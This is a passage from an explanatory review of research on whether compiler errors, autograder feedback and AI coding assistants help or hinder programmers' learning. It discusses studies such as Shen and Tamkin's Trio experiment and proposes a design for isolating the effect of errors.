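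The quotient can still help a teacher notice someone like Neville during class. It was weakly related to academic results in Jadud's own data, and one slide in Jadud's talk is titled "EQ: Mostly useless?" Rodrigo and colleagues (2009) had more success predicting students' test scores from similar measures, such as how many pairs of compilations contained the same error. *A New Metric to Quantify Repeated Compiler Errors for Novice Programmers* (Becker, 2016) proposes an alternative, repeated error density, which focuses on errors that students repeat several times in a row. All these measures may identify struggling students, but a struggling student's score can improve without the student understanding any more.

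### The dispute over better messages

If `';' expected` misled Neville, a clearer message might have saved him half an hour. From the 1990s onwards, many teachers built tools that added plain explanations to compiler messages. Few of them tested whether the explanations helped, and later experiments that did produced conflicting results.

Denny, Luxton-Reilly and Carpenter (2014) motivate their paper, *Enhancing Syntax Error Messages Appears Ineffectual*, with the example of one of their students at the University of Auckland, who spent nearly two hours on a short method to report whether the sum of two numbers was odd. The student gave up after 31 attempts without getting past the syntax errors, and so never found out whether the logic was right.

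They designed messages that showed the faulty line, explained the likely cause, and paired a small example of the same mistake with a corrected version. Their software recognised 53 types of error, which had accounted for 92% of the failed submissions in an earlier class. They randomly assigned students on an introductory Java course to see either these messages or the compiler's own while completing ten exercises.

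*Effective Compiler Error Message Enhancement for Novice Programming Students* (Becker, Glanville and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of Decaf, an editor that showed an explanation next to the original compiler message for 30 common errors. One year's students at a college in Dublin used Decaf without the explanations, and the next year's students used it with them.

Pettit, Homer and Gee added explanations of compiler errors to Athene, an autograder for a C++ course at Abilene Christian University in Texas. *Do Enhanced Compiler Error Messages Help Students?* (2017) compares the semesters before and after the change.

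| | Denny and colleagues | Becker and colleagues | Pettit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 83 students | About 200 students, 48,800 errors | 36,050 submissions over eight semesters |
| Comparison | Random assignment within one class | Two successive classes | Four semesters before, four after |
| Errors overall | 80 failed compilations per student with plain messages, 67 with enhanced ones (not significant) | 32% fewer errors with enhanced messages | No significant trend |
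| Repeated failures | No significant difference in the longest run of failed compilations on any exercise | Median of 37 runs of repeated errors per student with plain messages, 27 with enhanced ones | Same error again after 13.7% of plain messages and 14.0% of enhanced ones |

The positive result comes from the larger of the two Java experiments. For messages with explanations, the median number of errors per student fell from 132 to 109. Becker and colleagues found no significant difference between the two years for the many messages that Decaf left unchanged. If the second class had just been better at programming, both kinds of error should have become rarer.

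The check was not perfect. Becker's first report on the experiment, *An Effective Approach to Enhancing Compiler Error Messages* (2016), identified eight enhanced messages that students triggered significantly less often, but students also triggered a ninth message less often, even though Decaf had not changed it. This may have been chance, a difference between the two years, or knowledge that students carried over from a similar error that Decaf did explain. Carried-over knowledge would be evidence of learning, but the experiment cannot distinguish it from the other two explanations.

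Denny and colleagues had the better design because they assigned students randomly, which makes it unlikely that one group was stronger from the start. But students varied so much that the standard deviation in each group was larger than the average. With about 40 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a reduction as large as the one Becker and colleagues found. Enhanced messages didn't consistently shorten runs of failed compilations either, since the group that saw them had longer runs on four of the ten exercises.

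The Texas figures are hard to interpret, despite the near-identical percentages. Before the change, students repeated an error after 11.4% of messages. In the four semesters with enhanced messages, they did so after 14.0% of enhanced messages and 18.8% of plain ones. Both rates were higher than before, so something else had changed between the two periods. The comparison within the later semesters favours the enhanced messages, but Athene explained only the most common errors, which may have been easier to fix anyway.

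Students may also have changed how they used Athene. Of the 28 who answered a survey, 17 said they had submitted a program at least once just to see the enhanced message. One student knew that her program did not compile and submitted it because Athene's explanations were clearer than those on her own computer. Such submissions count as failures, so a helpful message could have raised the failure rate.

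In the same survey, 21 students said that the explanations helped them avoid the same mistakes in other programs. The submission data do not support this, because the share of submissions with compiler errors did not fall significantly after Athene began explaining the errors.

All three experiments measured students' work while the messages were on the screen, so even the positive result is mainly evidence about performance rather than learning. A student who clears an error in two attempts instead of four produces fewer errors and fewer repeats, even if they make the same mistake a week later.

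### Five explanations and a test of two

Prather, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *On Novices' Interaction with Compiler Error Messages*, proposed five possible reasons for the conflicting results:

1. Students do not read the enhanced messages.
2. Researchers have chosen the wrong outcome to study.
3. Any benefit is difficult to detect.
4. Poor design keeps students from understanding the messages.
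5. The messages are well designed, but students cannot make sense of them while they are also trying to write a program.

They tested the first and last of these in an introductory class that used Athene, whose messages they had rewritten. They gave six short quizzes to see whether students understood the messages when there was little else to think about. Each quiz showed faulty code with an error message and asked what was wrong and how to fix it. Every student saw plain messages in three quizzes and enhanced messages in the other three. The 27 students who took all six gave wrong answers 17% of the time with plain messages and 6% with enhanced ones, a statistically significant difference.

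For the test under pressure, all 31 students in the class met a researcher individually. They had 35 minutes to write a program that determined whether a list contained more positive or negative numbers, thinking aloud as they worked. Athene hid each explanation behind a button, so the researchers could see who opened it. The researchers judged an explanation helpful if the student's next edit fixed the error or moved towards a fix.

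The 21 students who finished the program opened 23 of the 31 explanations available to them, and 19 of these helped. The 10 students who did not finish opened only 9 of 29, and 3 of these helped. One student in this second group got the same message ten times in a row, ignored the explanation nine times, read it on the tenth and then corrected the error.

The first explanation is therefore wrong for most of these students but right for some of those who most needed help. This doesn't show that reading the explanations enabled the others to finish, because stronger students may both read more and program better, and a single student accounted for about half of the explanations shown to the unsuccessful group. The evidence on the fifth explanation is also mixed. The messages clearly worked in the quizzes, but the class did no better on the program than earlier classes with the same exercise.

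Pride may have been another obstacle. In a pilot study, the button was labeled "Need More Help?", and most participants did not want to press it, even those who were struggling. Some felt that pressing it would be almost like cheating. The researchers changed the label to "More Information".

The quizzes came closer to measuring understanding than the error counts did, because students had to say what was wrong. But they could see the message when they answered. Testing whether they had learned from it would have required showing them the same kind of fault later, without a message.

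### Type checkers and speed

Most experiments on type checkers have tested whether they save time. Hanenberg (2010), in *An Experiment About Static and Dynamic Type Systems*, had 49 participants write a parser, a program that works out the structure of a text. Some used a programming language that checked types before the program ran, and others used the same language without that check. Over about 27 hours of work, type checking had no clear effect on development time.

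Kleinschmager, Hanenberg and colleagues (2012) later reported more favourable results in *Do Static Type Systems Improve the Maintainability of Software Systems?*, which compared Java, whose compiler checks types, with Groovy, a related language in which programmers can leave types out. Type checking helped participants use unfamiliar, undocumented classes and fix type errors. It did not help them fix semantic errors, in which the types are consistent but the program does the wrong thing.

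These experiments measured speed and correctness, not learning. Neither tested whether people who had worked with a type checker later made fewer type errors without one, or understood the program better. The time saved could help or hinder learning. A developer who sees at once what kind of value a function needs may have more attention left for the design, or may skip the reading that would have taught them the code.

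### Submitting until the tests pass

Unlike a compiler error, a failing test comes from a program that runs, so a beginner has to compare what the program did with what it should have done. With an autograder, however, students can also keep changing things and resubmitting until the score rises.

Some students don't look at autograder feedback. Zhang, Burte and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-grader Feedback Utilization and Its Impacts*, followed 199 students in a Python course at five American community colleges. Each submission produced a web page of feedback, and the researchers logged whether the student opened it. Students never opened 28% of the pages. When a submission earned less than full marks, the student's next one scored higher in 38% of cases if they had opened the feedback and in 34% if they had not.

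The difference is small, and conscientious students may be more likely both to open the page and to improve their code. The course also ran in 2022–23, when ChatGPT first became available, so some students may have had other help. About a third of the submissions that followed unread feedback scored higher than the ones before them, so a rising score is weak evidence that a student has used the feedback.

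Other students relied on automatic feedback too much. According to Denny and colleagues, Schorsch, who built a checker for Pascal programs in 1995, saw some students in one class ignore its messages while others came to depend on them for debugging. In Texas, Pettit and colleagues saw students resubmit, unchanged, programs that they knew did not compile, apparently hoping Athene would give a different result.

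Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues (2021), in *STOP THE (AUTOGRADER) INSANITY*, quote a teacher who had watched a student "simply clicking until green without even reading the question". They saw a more sophisticated version of this in their own third-year software engineering course at the University of British Columbia, where students were supposed to write tests for their projects. Many used the autograder in place of their own tests and used its score to guide their work.

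Teachers have tried to discourage this by making students wait between submissions or capping the number of submissions. In the autumn of 2019, students on the British Columbia course could ask for a grade only once every 12 hours. Even so, 46% of the 163 student pairs submitted at least one version that scored lower than the one before. Waiting made guesses less frequent but didn't require students to check them before submitting.

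The following term, Baniassad and colleagues removed the waiting time and penalised any submission that lowered the score. A pair permanently lost half of the drop, so falling from 89% to 87% reduced the final grade by one percentage point. The teachers waived the penalty for each pair's worst drop. They explained the rule by comparing the autograder to a client, who should never receive a new version that works worse than the old one.

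| | Autumn 2019, no penalty | Winter 2020, penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of students | 163 | 137 |
| Average submissions per pair | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| Submissions that lowered the score | 8.5% | 2% |
| Pairs whose score fell at least once | 46% | 6.5% |
| Median grade | 97% | 96% |
| Average grade | 92% | 82% |

Students submitted about half as often, and their scores rarely fell. When asked an open question about whether the penalty had changed how they worked, 83 of 241 students said they had tested their own code more. One wrote that in earlier courses, "I would just make changes and test using the autograder". This student had therefore passed courses by constantly relying on failing tests for guidance, without writing a thorough test suite.

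The penalty also had drawbacks. While the median grade hardly changed, the average fell by ten points because more pairs did badly. Fifty students mentioned stress. Twelve pairs stopped at 90% to 95% because they did not want to risk a penalty, and one pair waited so long to submit that they missed the deadline and failed.

Baniassad and colleagues suspect that earlier grades had been too high because students could improve them by guessing, but they call this conjecture. They also could not compare the quality of students' tests, because the course had stopped giving marks for test coverage (the share of the code that the tests run) and many students no longer handed in their tests. The course had also introduced some simple tests that students could run before submitting. The experiment shows that students will submit more carefully when bad guesses are penalized, but it did not test whether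 they became better at finding faults.

### Working programs and what students remembered

Schooler and Anderson took feedback away from their LISP learners and tested them later. None of the classroom studies did this, though the think-aloud sessions in Texas came close by accident.

Students on that course normally wrote programs on their own computers, and many began each new one by copying an old one. The course set about 75 small assignments over the semester, so they had plenty to copy by the sixth week, when the sessions took place. In the sessions they had only a plain text editor and Athene. Six of the ten students who failed to finish could not get the basic structure of a C++ program right. Prather and colleagues report that they could not remember the opening lines that load standard libraries or how to write `main`, the function where every program starts. Without these six,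 the average score would have been 85%, in line with earlier classes, instead of 67%.

Almost every program on the course needs the standard opening lines, so these students had presumably handed in working programs for weeks without learning to write those lines. Students can forget them and still understand programming, and talking aloud in front of a researcher may have made the task harder.

Even before AI, therefore, students could use verifier feedback to get a program working without learning much. They could comment out the faulty line, delete the declaration that the compiler was checking, copy an old program or submit guesses until the score went up. Many students did learn to program in these courses, and errors may well have helped them, but these studies cannot show how much.

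A student who would have cleared an error by guessing may lose very little by handing it to an AI system. The loss is greater when the student would have worked out the cause, as Neville may have done when he finally moved his declaration inside the brace. A fair test of AI's effect has to compare people who use it with people who actually worked without it, not with an imagined programmer who learns from every error message.

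## The experiment that counted the errors developers met

Shen and Tamkin compared programmers who had an AI assistant with programmers who worked without one. Both groups were learning Trio, the library in which a missing `await` lets a program end normally without doing its job. The researchers watched screen recordings and logged every error participants encountered. They concluded that the AI users learned less, and attributed the other group's lead to encountering errors and fixing them independently. The experiment is good evidence that the assistant reduced learning, but much weaker evidence that encountering fewer errors was the reason.

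### How the experiment worked

The 52 participants came from a crowd-work platform and each earned a flat $150. All had more than a year of Python experience, wrote Python at least once a week, had tried AI coding tools and had never used Trio. Anthropic, whose fellows programme supported the study, calls them "mostly junior" in its summary, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

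After a short warm-up in ordinary Python, participants had up to 35 minutes for two Trio tasks. The first was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and the second was to fetch records and handle missing ones. Everyone could use written instructions, short explanations of the Trio concepts, and web search. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The assistant could see their code and write a complete solution on request. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible and said that a quiz would follow.

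Participants could not use AI for the quiz, which had 14 questions worth 27 points. They had to explain concepts, say what code did, and find bugs. They did not have to write code, because Shen and Tamkin did not want small syntax errors to affect the scores.

The researchers had surprising difficulty keeping the control group from using AI. In the first pilot study, 35% of that group used it anyway, and in the next, about 25% did despite stricter warnings. The researchers then switched to another platform, where they could check for AI use with screen recordings.

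In the last pilot, with 20 people, the control group lost a lot of time to ordinary Python syntax, such as exception handling and string formatting. Only 60% of that group finished both tasks, compared with 90% of the AI group. Shen and Tamkin considered these difficulties irrelevant to learning Trio, so they added syntax hints to the main experiment, which removed some of these errors.

### Scores and times

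| | No AI | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 26 | 26 |
| Average quiz score | 65–67% | 50% |
| Average time on the tasks | About 25 min | About 23 min |
| Did not finish the second task | 4 | 0 |
| Median number of errors | 3 | 1 |
| Range of errors for the middle half of the group | 2–5 | 0–3 |

The control group scored 4.15 points higher on the 27-point quiz (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person without AI did better than about 77% of those with it. The paper calls this a 17% difference, but 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% and 67%, while its chart shows the control group at about 65%, which fits the smaller figure. Both figures are in percentage points. In relative terms, the AI group's average was roughly a quarter below the control group's.

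The estimate is imprecise because there were so few participants. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point to about 7, so the true effect could be slight or very large. The groups also differed a little from the start, as often happens with random assignment in small groups. Six people in the control group had full marks on an earlier test of asynchronous programming, compared with three in the AI group. Adjusting for speed in the warm-up barely changed the result (d = 0.725), but the paper reports no adjustment for the earlier test.

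The AI group saved about two minutes, which could easily be chance (p = 0.391). But everyone in that group finished both tasks, so the assistant probably did improve performance somewhat. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, points out that half the AI users spent time retyping some or all of the assistant's code by hand, and calculates that the others worked about 25% faster than the control group. That comparison excludes half of a randomly assigned group because of how they chose to work, so it cannot show how much time the assistant would save. It does suggest that the small average saving is a poor guide to how much time AI can save people who simply paste its code.

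Goedecke also argues that developers who learn less from each task could make up for it by doing more tasks. If they learn 75% as much per task, they need to complete a third more tasks to learn the same amount. The AI group in this experiment worked only about 8% faster. Modern agents may speed developers up far more than that, but extra tasks will help only if developers learn something new from them.

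The AI users seem to have noticed that they were learning less. They rated their own learning lower than the control group did, and some wrote that they had been lazy or that they wished they had read the explanations. One was surprised to have learned so little about `start_soon`: "like I picked up nothing about that in terms of deeper understanding".

The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on the code-reading questions. This pattern makes sense, since both groups read Trio code but the control group had more practice finding out why it failed. Confirming it would take another experiment, because Shen and Tamkin had not planned this analysis, and splitting a 14-question quiz three ways leaves only a few questions of each type.

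sicpers.info's *Opinionated Read* looks at experience instead, and suggests that AI made the least experienced developers much faster at no cost to their learning. Only four participants had three years' experience or less, two in each group, so the data cannot support that reading.

### Which errors could teach Trio

Participants usually wrote most of a task before running it for the first time, and for many AI users it worked on that first run. Twelve people completed both tasks without an error, and only two of them were in the control group. But the groups overlapped, since at least a quarter of the AI users met three or more errors.

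The most common errors in the experiment were NameError and AttributeError, which Python raises when it cannot find a name that the code uses. These were typically typos that participants quickly corrected. The control group also encountered many more Trio-specific errors: the "never awaited" warning and the TypeError raised when code passes a coroutine object where Trio expects an async function.

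If someone types `nursrey.start_soon(pause)`, Python reports that the name `nursrey` is not defined, and the programmer can correct the spelling without knowing what a nursery is. In `nursery.start_soon(pause())`, the names are right but the parentheses are a mistake, and the programmer has to know what they do to understand it. The quiz tested this knowledge, and its topics included when to use `await`, how to start functions in Trio, and how to debug a coroutine that the program never awaited.

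Someone who had repaired that last fault during the tasks had therefore practised for part of the quiz. This makes Shen and Tamkin's explanation plausible, but the control group's debugging scores may reflect improvement at finding a few Trio faults rather than at debugging in general. The paper prints only sample questions, so readers can't check how closely the quiz matched the errors people had met.

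### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six groups by what they asked, how often they asked and how much code they wrote themselves. The group sizes in the paper add up to 24 of the 26 users.

| Pattern | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
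| Asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Left all the code to the AI | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then left the code to the AI | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the control group, while the other 12 averaged about 33%, so few people scored near the overall average of 50%. People could still learn Trio with an assistant, but many used the assistant in ways associated with very low scores.

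The seven people who asked the assistant only conceptual questions met many errors, fixed them by hand and scored 65%. The four who kept taking their problems to the assistant scored 24%, even though they spent the longest on the tasks. This is the closest the experiment comes to comparing people who fix errors themselves with people who pass them to the assistant.

The query counts make the comparison look less solid. Across the whole AI group, Shen and Tamkin recorded 79 requests for explanations and 51 for code, but only nine for debugging, a category that includes pasted error messages and requests to check whether code was right. The four people in the debugging pattern made 5 to 15 queries each, or at least 20 altogether, so most of their queries must have been about something else. Their low scores may therefore have little to do with how they handled errors.

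People who used a larger share of their queries for debugging scored lower (r = −0.41, p = 0.043) and took longer. But people who don't understand the code are more likely to need help with it, so poor understanding may have caused both the debugging queries and the low scores.

*Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, a programmer's critique, uses the same four people to question the explanation that time and errors produced learning. They spent the longest and kept running into problems, so they should have done well, but they did not. The critique also states that they met the most errors, though the paper it reviews does not give error counts for each pattern. The objection works against the idea that simply seeing an error teaches something, but not against the claim that people learn by resolving errors themselves, because these four relied on the assistant for that.

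The two people with the highest scores are harder to reconcile with the error explanation. They let the AI write the code, then asked about it until they understood it, and scored 86%. If they met few errors, as most people with AI-written code did, they learned the concepts some other way. Two people are too few to prove much, but their result fits Corbett and Anderson's conclusion that learning depends on the product of problem solving, not the process.

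People who retyped the assistant's code into their editor scored about the same as those who pasted it. This is consistent with the generation effect, because retyping code does not require working it out.

### Did the missing errors cause the lower scores?

The experiment randomly assigned access to the assistant, so the assistant probably caused the difference in quiz scores. The errors each developer met were not randomly assigned, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* notes that the experiment only observed how people used AI.

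Developers who used the AI assistant met fewer errors, but they also spent less time writing code, and one admitted to reading the introduction to Trio less closely than usual. Any of these changes could have lowered their scores. In their paper, Shen and Tamkin attribute the control group's learning to encountering and resolving errors. In its summary, Anthropic calls this a hypothesis and says the study does not establish a causal link between the six patterns and learning.

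Some people in the control group met five errors and others two, but the paper does not compare their scores. Such a comparison would be misleading, because weaker programmers may both meet more errors and score lower. Suppose people learn enough from each Trio error to raise their quiz score by one point. A strong programmer who would otherwise score 20 meets one error and scores 21. A weaker one who would otherwise score 12 meets five and scores 17. The person with more errors has the lower score, even though each error helped. Something similar happened with coding time. Within each group, people who spent longer actively coding had lower scores, probably because experienced programmers needed less time.

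*Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* argues that the experiment shows nothing about AI and learning, because the control group had worse tools. The browser-based editor apparently lacked code completion, the feature that suggests names as a programmer types, while the AI group could ask the chat assistant for any syntax they had forgotten. The time limit made this handicap more stressful.

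This is a fair criticism of the comparison of speeds. It is less convincing as an explanation of the quiz scores, because we would expect poor tools and stress to hurt the control group, which did better. Code completion would mainly have prevented misspelt names, and those errors taught little about Trio. The time pressure matters more to whether the result applies outside the experiment. Participants had no lasting reason to learn Trio, and one AI user wrote that the time limit had kept them from understanding the library as well as they wanted. Developers who must maintain their code for years may use an assistant more carefully.

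Goedecke objects that GPT-4o was already out of date. A stronger chat model would probably have changed little, since GPT-4o could solve both tasks completely. Coding agents are a bigger change, and Shen and Tamkin expect developers to learn even less with them, partly because writing a question to a chatbot at least takes some thought. Some of their participants spent several minutes on a single question, rereading the instructions as they wrote.

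### Delayed tests and conflicting results

The quiz came immediately after the tasks, but measuring learning requires a delayed test. A writer at sicpers.info asks what a quiz four hours, a day or a week later would have found, and whether the quiz scores would predict how well people did on a related task after a week.

A later experiment makes it less likely that the gap would have disappeared overnight. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, found that students who had used ChatGPT for C exercises remembered less than students who had used web search, and that the difference was about as large after 48 hours as at the start. The researchers asked the same questions both times, so the second test may partly have measured memory of the first.

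Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite effect. They gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Their accounts ran GPT-4o, the same model used in the Trio experiment.

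The instructions may explain part of the conflict. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn the topic, and paid them based on how well they did. Shen and Tamkin paid participants a flat fee and asked them to work quickly. Students in the essay experiment also used AI mostly to explain concepts, and only 9% of the AI users mainly had it do the work for them. Those students had lost their advantage in essay quality a week later, when they had to write without AI.

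Another difference between the two experiments fits Shen and Tamkin's hypothesis. A programmer without AI gets corrections from Python, but no machine verifier checks an essay. A student who misunderstands gene editing can write a fluent paragraph about it and get no error message, so the assistant has no error diagnosis to take over and may be the only source of correction. This is only a suggestion, because the experiments differ in so many other ways.

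Other studies from 2026 examine different tools or make different comparisons. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compares users of coding agents with users of a chatbot, and *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) tests how well people understand code that they wrote alone, wrote with AI or had never seen. Neither repeats the Trio experiment or assigns errors at random. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of competitive programmers, found that newer users practised differently from older ones but could not show that AI was the cause. For causal evidence, it cites Shen and Tamkin's trial, which is small, with 52 participants, and can support a causal claim only about access to AI, not about the errors.

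### An experiment that would isolate the errors

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* proposes randomising the kind of help an AI gives: answers, hints, feedback on a person's attempt or an evaluation of it. Participants would later take tests without AI, including some on new problems. Such an experiment would show which kinds of help preserve learning. But participants would still meet only the errors their own code produced, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of those errors from the effect of ability.

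To separate the two, researchers would have to plant the errors. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) studied how students respond to AI code with deliberate bugs. For Trio, each participant could receive six short AI-written programs, each built around a different concept. Three programs, chosen at random for each person, would contain a conceptual fault, such as a missing `await`, and the other three would contain a misspelt name. Everyone would spend the same time on each program, using any time left after the repair to study the working code.

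A second draw would decide how participants dealt with all six faults:

| Group | What happens to each fault |
|---|---|
| Repair by hand | The participant sees the error message and repairs the code using the documentation |
| Passing the error on | The participant sees the message, and an AI repairs the code without comment |
| Passing the error on, with an explanation | The participant sees the message, and an AI repairs the code and explains the cause |
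| Repair inside the agent's loop | An agent repairs the code before the participant sees it |

A week later, participants would work without AI on new programs with different faults that depend on the same six concepts. Someone who had dealt with a missing `await` might have to work out why `nursery.start_soon(pause())` fails. Some of the programs should finish without any message, as the original Trio program nearly does, to test whether people notice that something is wrong.

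The most important comparison would be between each person's results on the three concepts that came with a conceptual fault and their results on the three that came with a spelling mistake. Strong and weak programmers would meet the same number of each, so ability could not produce the difference. If Shen and Tamkin are right, people who repaired the faults by hand should do better on the concepts behind the conceptual faults than on the other three. The agent group should show no difference, because they would have seen six working programs and no errors. A difference in that group would point to a flaw in the experiment.

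The group that received explanations would show whether people need to repair a fault themselves to learn from it. If this group did as well as the people who repaired by hand, a developer could leave the repair to an AI and still learn from the fault, provided the AI explained it and the developer paid attention. If the group did no better than the people who got a repair without an explanation, developers would need to diagnose the fault themselves to learn from it.

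Such an experiment would need more people than Shen and Tamkin had. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is that 16/d² people per group give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. An effect as large as the one they found would require about 29 people per group. If the missing errors accounted for only half of that effect, each group would need about 118. Comparing people with themselves would reduce the number needed for the main question, but not for comparisons between the four groups.

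## Experiments on recall and understanding after AI wrote the code

Shen and Tamkin tested whether people had learned a library. Most other controlled experiments on AI coding help tested only whether people remembered the program they had just submitted, or understood it well enough to change it or find a fault in it. Few tested skill, meaning what people can do with a new program and no help.

Poor recall of one program is weak evidence that a developer is losing the ability to judge code, because a skilled developer who has forgotten how a program works can read it again. Poor understanding is still a problem if the program fails and someone has to repair it quickly.

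### An agent or a restricted chatbot

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur and colleagues gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a browser game called zic-zac-zoe, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Players place two symbols per turn and win by filling a row or column, but not a diagonal. The page also had to be centred and show whose turn it was.

Half the students, chosen at random, had a coding agent that edited their files and showed them each change to accept or reject. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write the program themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The study had no group without AI, partly because people assigned to such groups often use ChatGPT anyway, as Shen and Tamkin found in their pilots.

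Students could play their game in a preview but could not see the 15 rules the researchers used to score it. A student whose game wrongly counted diagonals had to notice the mistake by playing.

The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements. The students then took a surprise quiz of 12 questions, which a language model had adapted to each student's own code. One question showed the line of the page that displays whose turn it is, labelled `status`, and the JavaScript that looks up that label. Students had to say what would happen if someone changed the label to `game-status` and left the rest of the code alone. The display would never update, because the JavaScript would look up a label that no longer existed.

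| Question | Agent | Chatbot | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names and elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

Chatbot users outscored agent users by more than 0.80 standard deviations on the whole quiz (p < 0.002). The gap was widest when students had to recognise their own code, where agent users scored little above the 50% expected from guessing. That task tests memory, so it favours people who typed the code. Agent users also had more to remember, since their JavaScript files averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for chatbot users.

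The questions about the purpose of the code are better evidence that agent users understood less. But the two groups were equally good at predicting the effect of a change, the task closest to diagnosing a fault. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how the site behaved. Both groups got about a quarter of these questions wrong, so a difference could have appeared.

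A working game was a poor indicator of whether the student understood it. Balepur and colleagues predicted quiz scores from the tool a student used, an earlier test of web programming and the interaction between the two. These explained 40% of the variation in scores. Adding how well the student had completed the game raised this only to 42%. Students who used the agent made equally good games whether they knew a little or a lot about web programming, but those who knew little did worse on the quiz.

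In a final task, students had 20 minutes to extend their own game with a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button, with only the restricted chatbot for AI help. The former agent users did about as well as the others. Balepur and colleagues estimate that starting from better code raised the agent users' scores by about 18 percentage points, but understanding it less lowered them by about 20, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. These estimates are tentative because the study did not randomly assign students' level of understanding. The results of this task are less alarming than the quiz scores, at least for small additions to a small program.

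How agent users reviewed the edits also seemed to matter. The six students who sometimes sent a new prompt without deciding on the last edit, which automatically accepted it, averaged 62% on the quiz. The seven who sometimes accepted changes file by file averaged 78%, still below the typical chatbot user. Students who accepted changes file by file had also done better on the earlier web programming test. The pattern remained after adjusting for this, but the groups were small, and careful students may simply review more and understand more.

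The agent left students little debugging to do. Students reported a problem in only about 4% of their prompts and copied the task's requirements in almost 80%. Some said they didn't want to review the changes once they could see the site working in the preview.

### Finding faults that no tool reported

A developer overseeing an AI sometimes has to find a fault that every check has missed. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, by Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, tested a similar task with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method alone, wrote another with a chat assistant, and read only the description of a third. They then looked for faults that the researchers had planted in all three programs. The experiment compared each participant's performance across the three conditions, so differences in ability between groups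 could not explain the result.

The planted faults changed what the program did without stopping it from compiling. One kind replaced `else if` with `if`, as in this invented example:

```java
if (percent >= 90)      grade = "A";
else if (percent >= 75) grade = "B";
```

Without the `else`, a student with 95% first gets an A, which the next line changes to a B. Participants had to find such faults by reading, because they could not run the code or use any other tool.

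The participants had received plenty of verifier feedback while programming. Each project came with two simple tests that they could extend. When a participant submitted a method, the researchers ran a fuller set of tests and, if one failed, showed the participant the expected and actual results. AI users also had faults to fix, because the assistant ran a fairly small model, Qwen3-32B, that could not solve one of the three tasks at the first attempt.

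| | Written alone | Written with AI | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Time per fault found, adjusted | 33 seconds | 42 seconds | 87 seconds |
| Wrong markings | 2% | 3% | 13% |

Each person's own programs contained four faults, so the difference between 88.5% and 80% is about a third of a fault per person. The time saved on code that people had written alone is also uncertain, and could be anywhere from 1% to 38%. Participants knew AI-written code much better than code they had never seen, so prompting, testing and repairing had taught them a lot about it.

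Part of the advantage came from memory. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in programs they had written alone, compared with 34% in programs written with AI. Remembering the code helps developers maintain their own work, but not review someone else's.

The AI saved about ten minutes of programming time per task, and finding the faults afterwards took only 30 seconds longer. However, participants also missed more faults, and developers don't know when they have missed a fault, although they do know when they are spending longer searching.

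Five participants gave the most direct testimony in these experiments that people learn from their errors. They said they knew where to look later because, in the words of one, they had "already made the mistakes" while programming. But these were only five people describing programs they had just finished, so their testimony does not show that the knowledge would help with other programs.

Passing tests seem to have led some participants to stop reading the AI's code. Ten said they had checked it only superficially, and one explained, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." Screen recordings show that participants still ran the tests about as often with AI as without it.

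Six others described getting stuck when they gave errors to AI in their usual work. They pasted in an error message, ran the new code, got another error and repeated this without solving the problem or understanding it better. In the experiment, participants found faults more slowly if more of their final code came from the AI and if they had copied more of the task description into their prompts. Participants chose how to use the AI, so less engaged ones may have both copied more and searched less carefully.

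### When the loss happens

Bergh and colleagues tested students' memory immediately after a coding task and again two days later. They analysed results from 55 computer science students, mostly novices, who had 30 minutes to complete three functions in C. Students used either ChatGPT or Google with its AI answers switched off, and an autograder scored their code. The students then answered ten open questions from memory, some about general programming concepts and others about details of the code they had submitted.

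| | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
| Recall immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Average time on the tasks | 16 min | 24 min |

The differences in recall are fairly large, at 0.71 standard deviations immediately and 0.77 two days later. But the groups did not differ significantly in how much they forgot over those two days, so the ChatGPT users seem to have learned less during the session rather than forgotten it faster. If so, a developer who returns to AI-written code after a few days cannot rely on a quick look to refresh their understanding, because they may never have understood the code well.

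However, the experiment was not well suited to detecting faster forgetting. Neither group's score fell by more than about two percentage points, which left little room for a difference. Taking the first quiz may also have helped both groups remember, so someone who gets no quiz and returns to the code after a month could forget much more.

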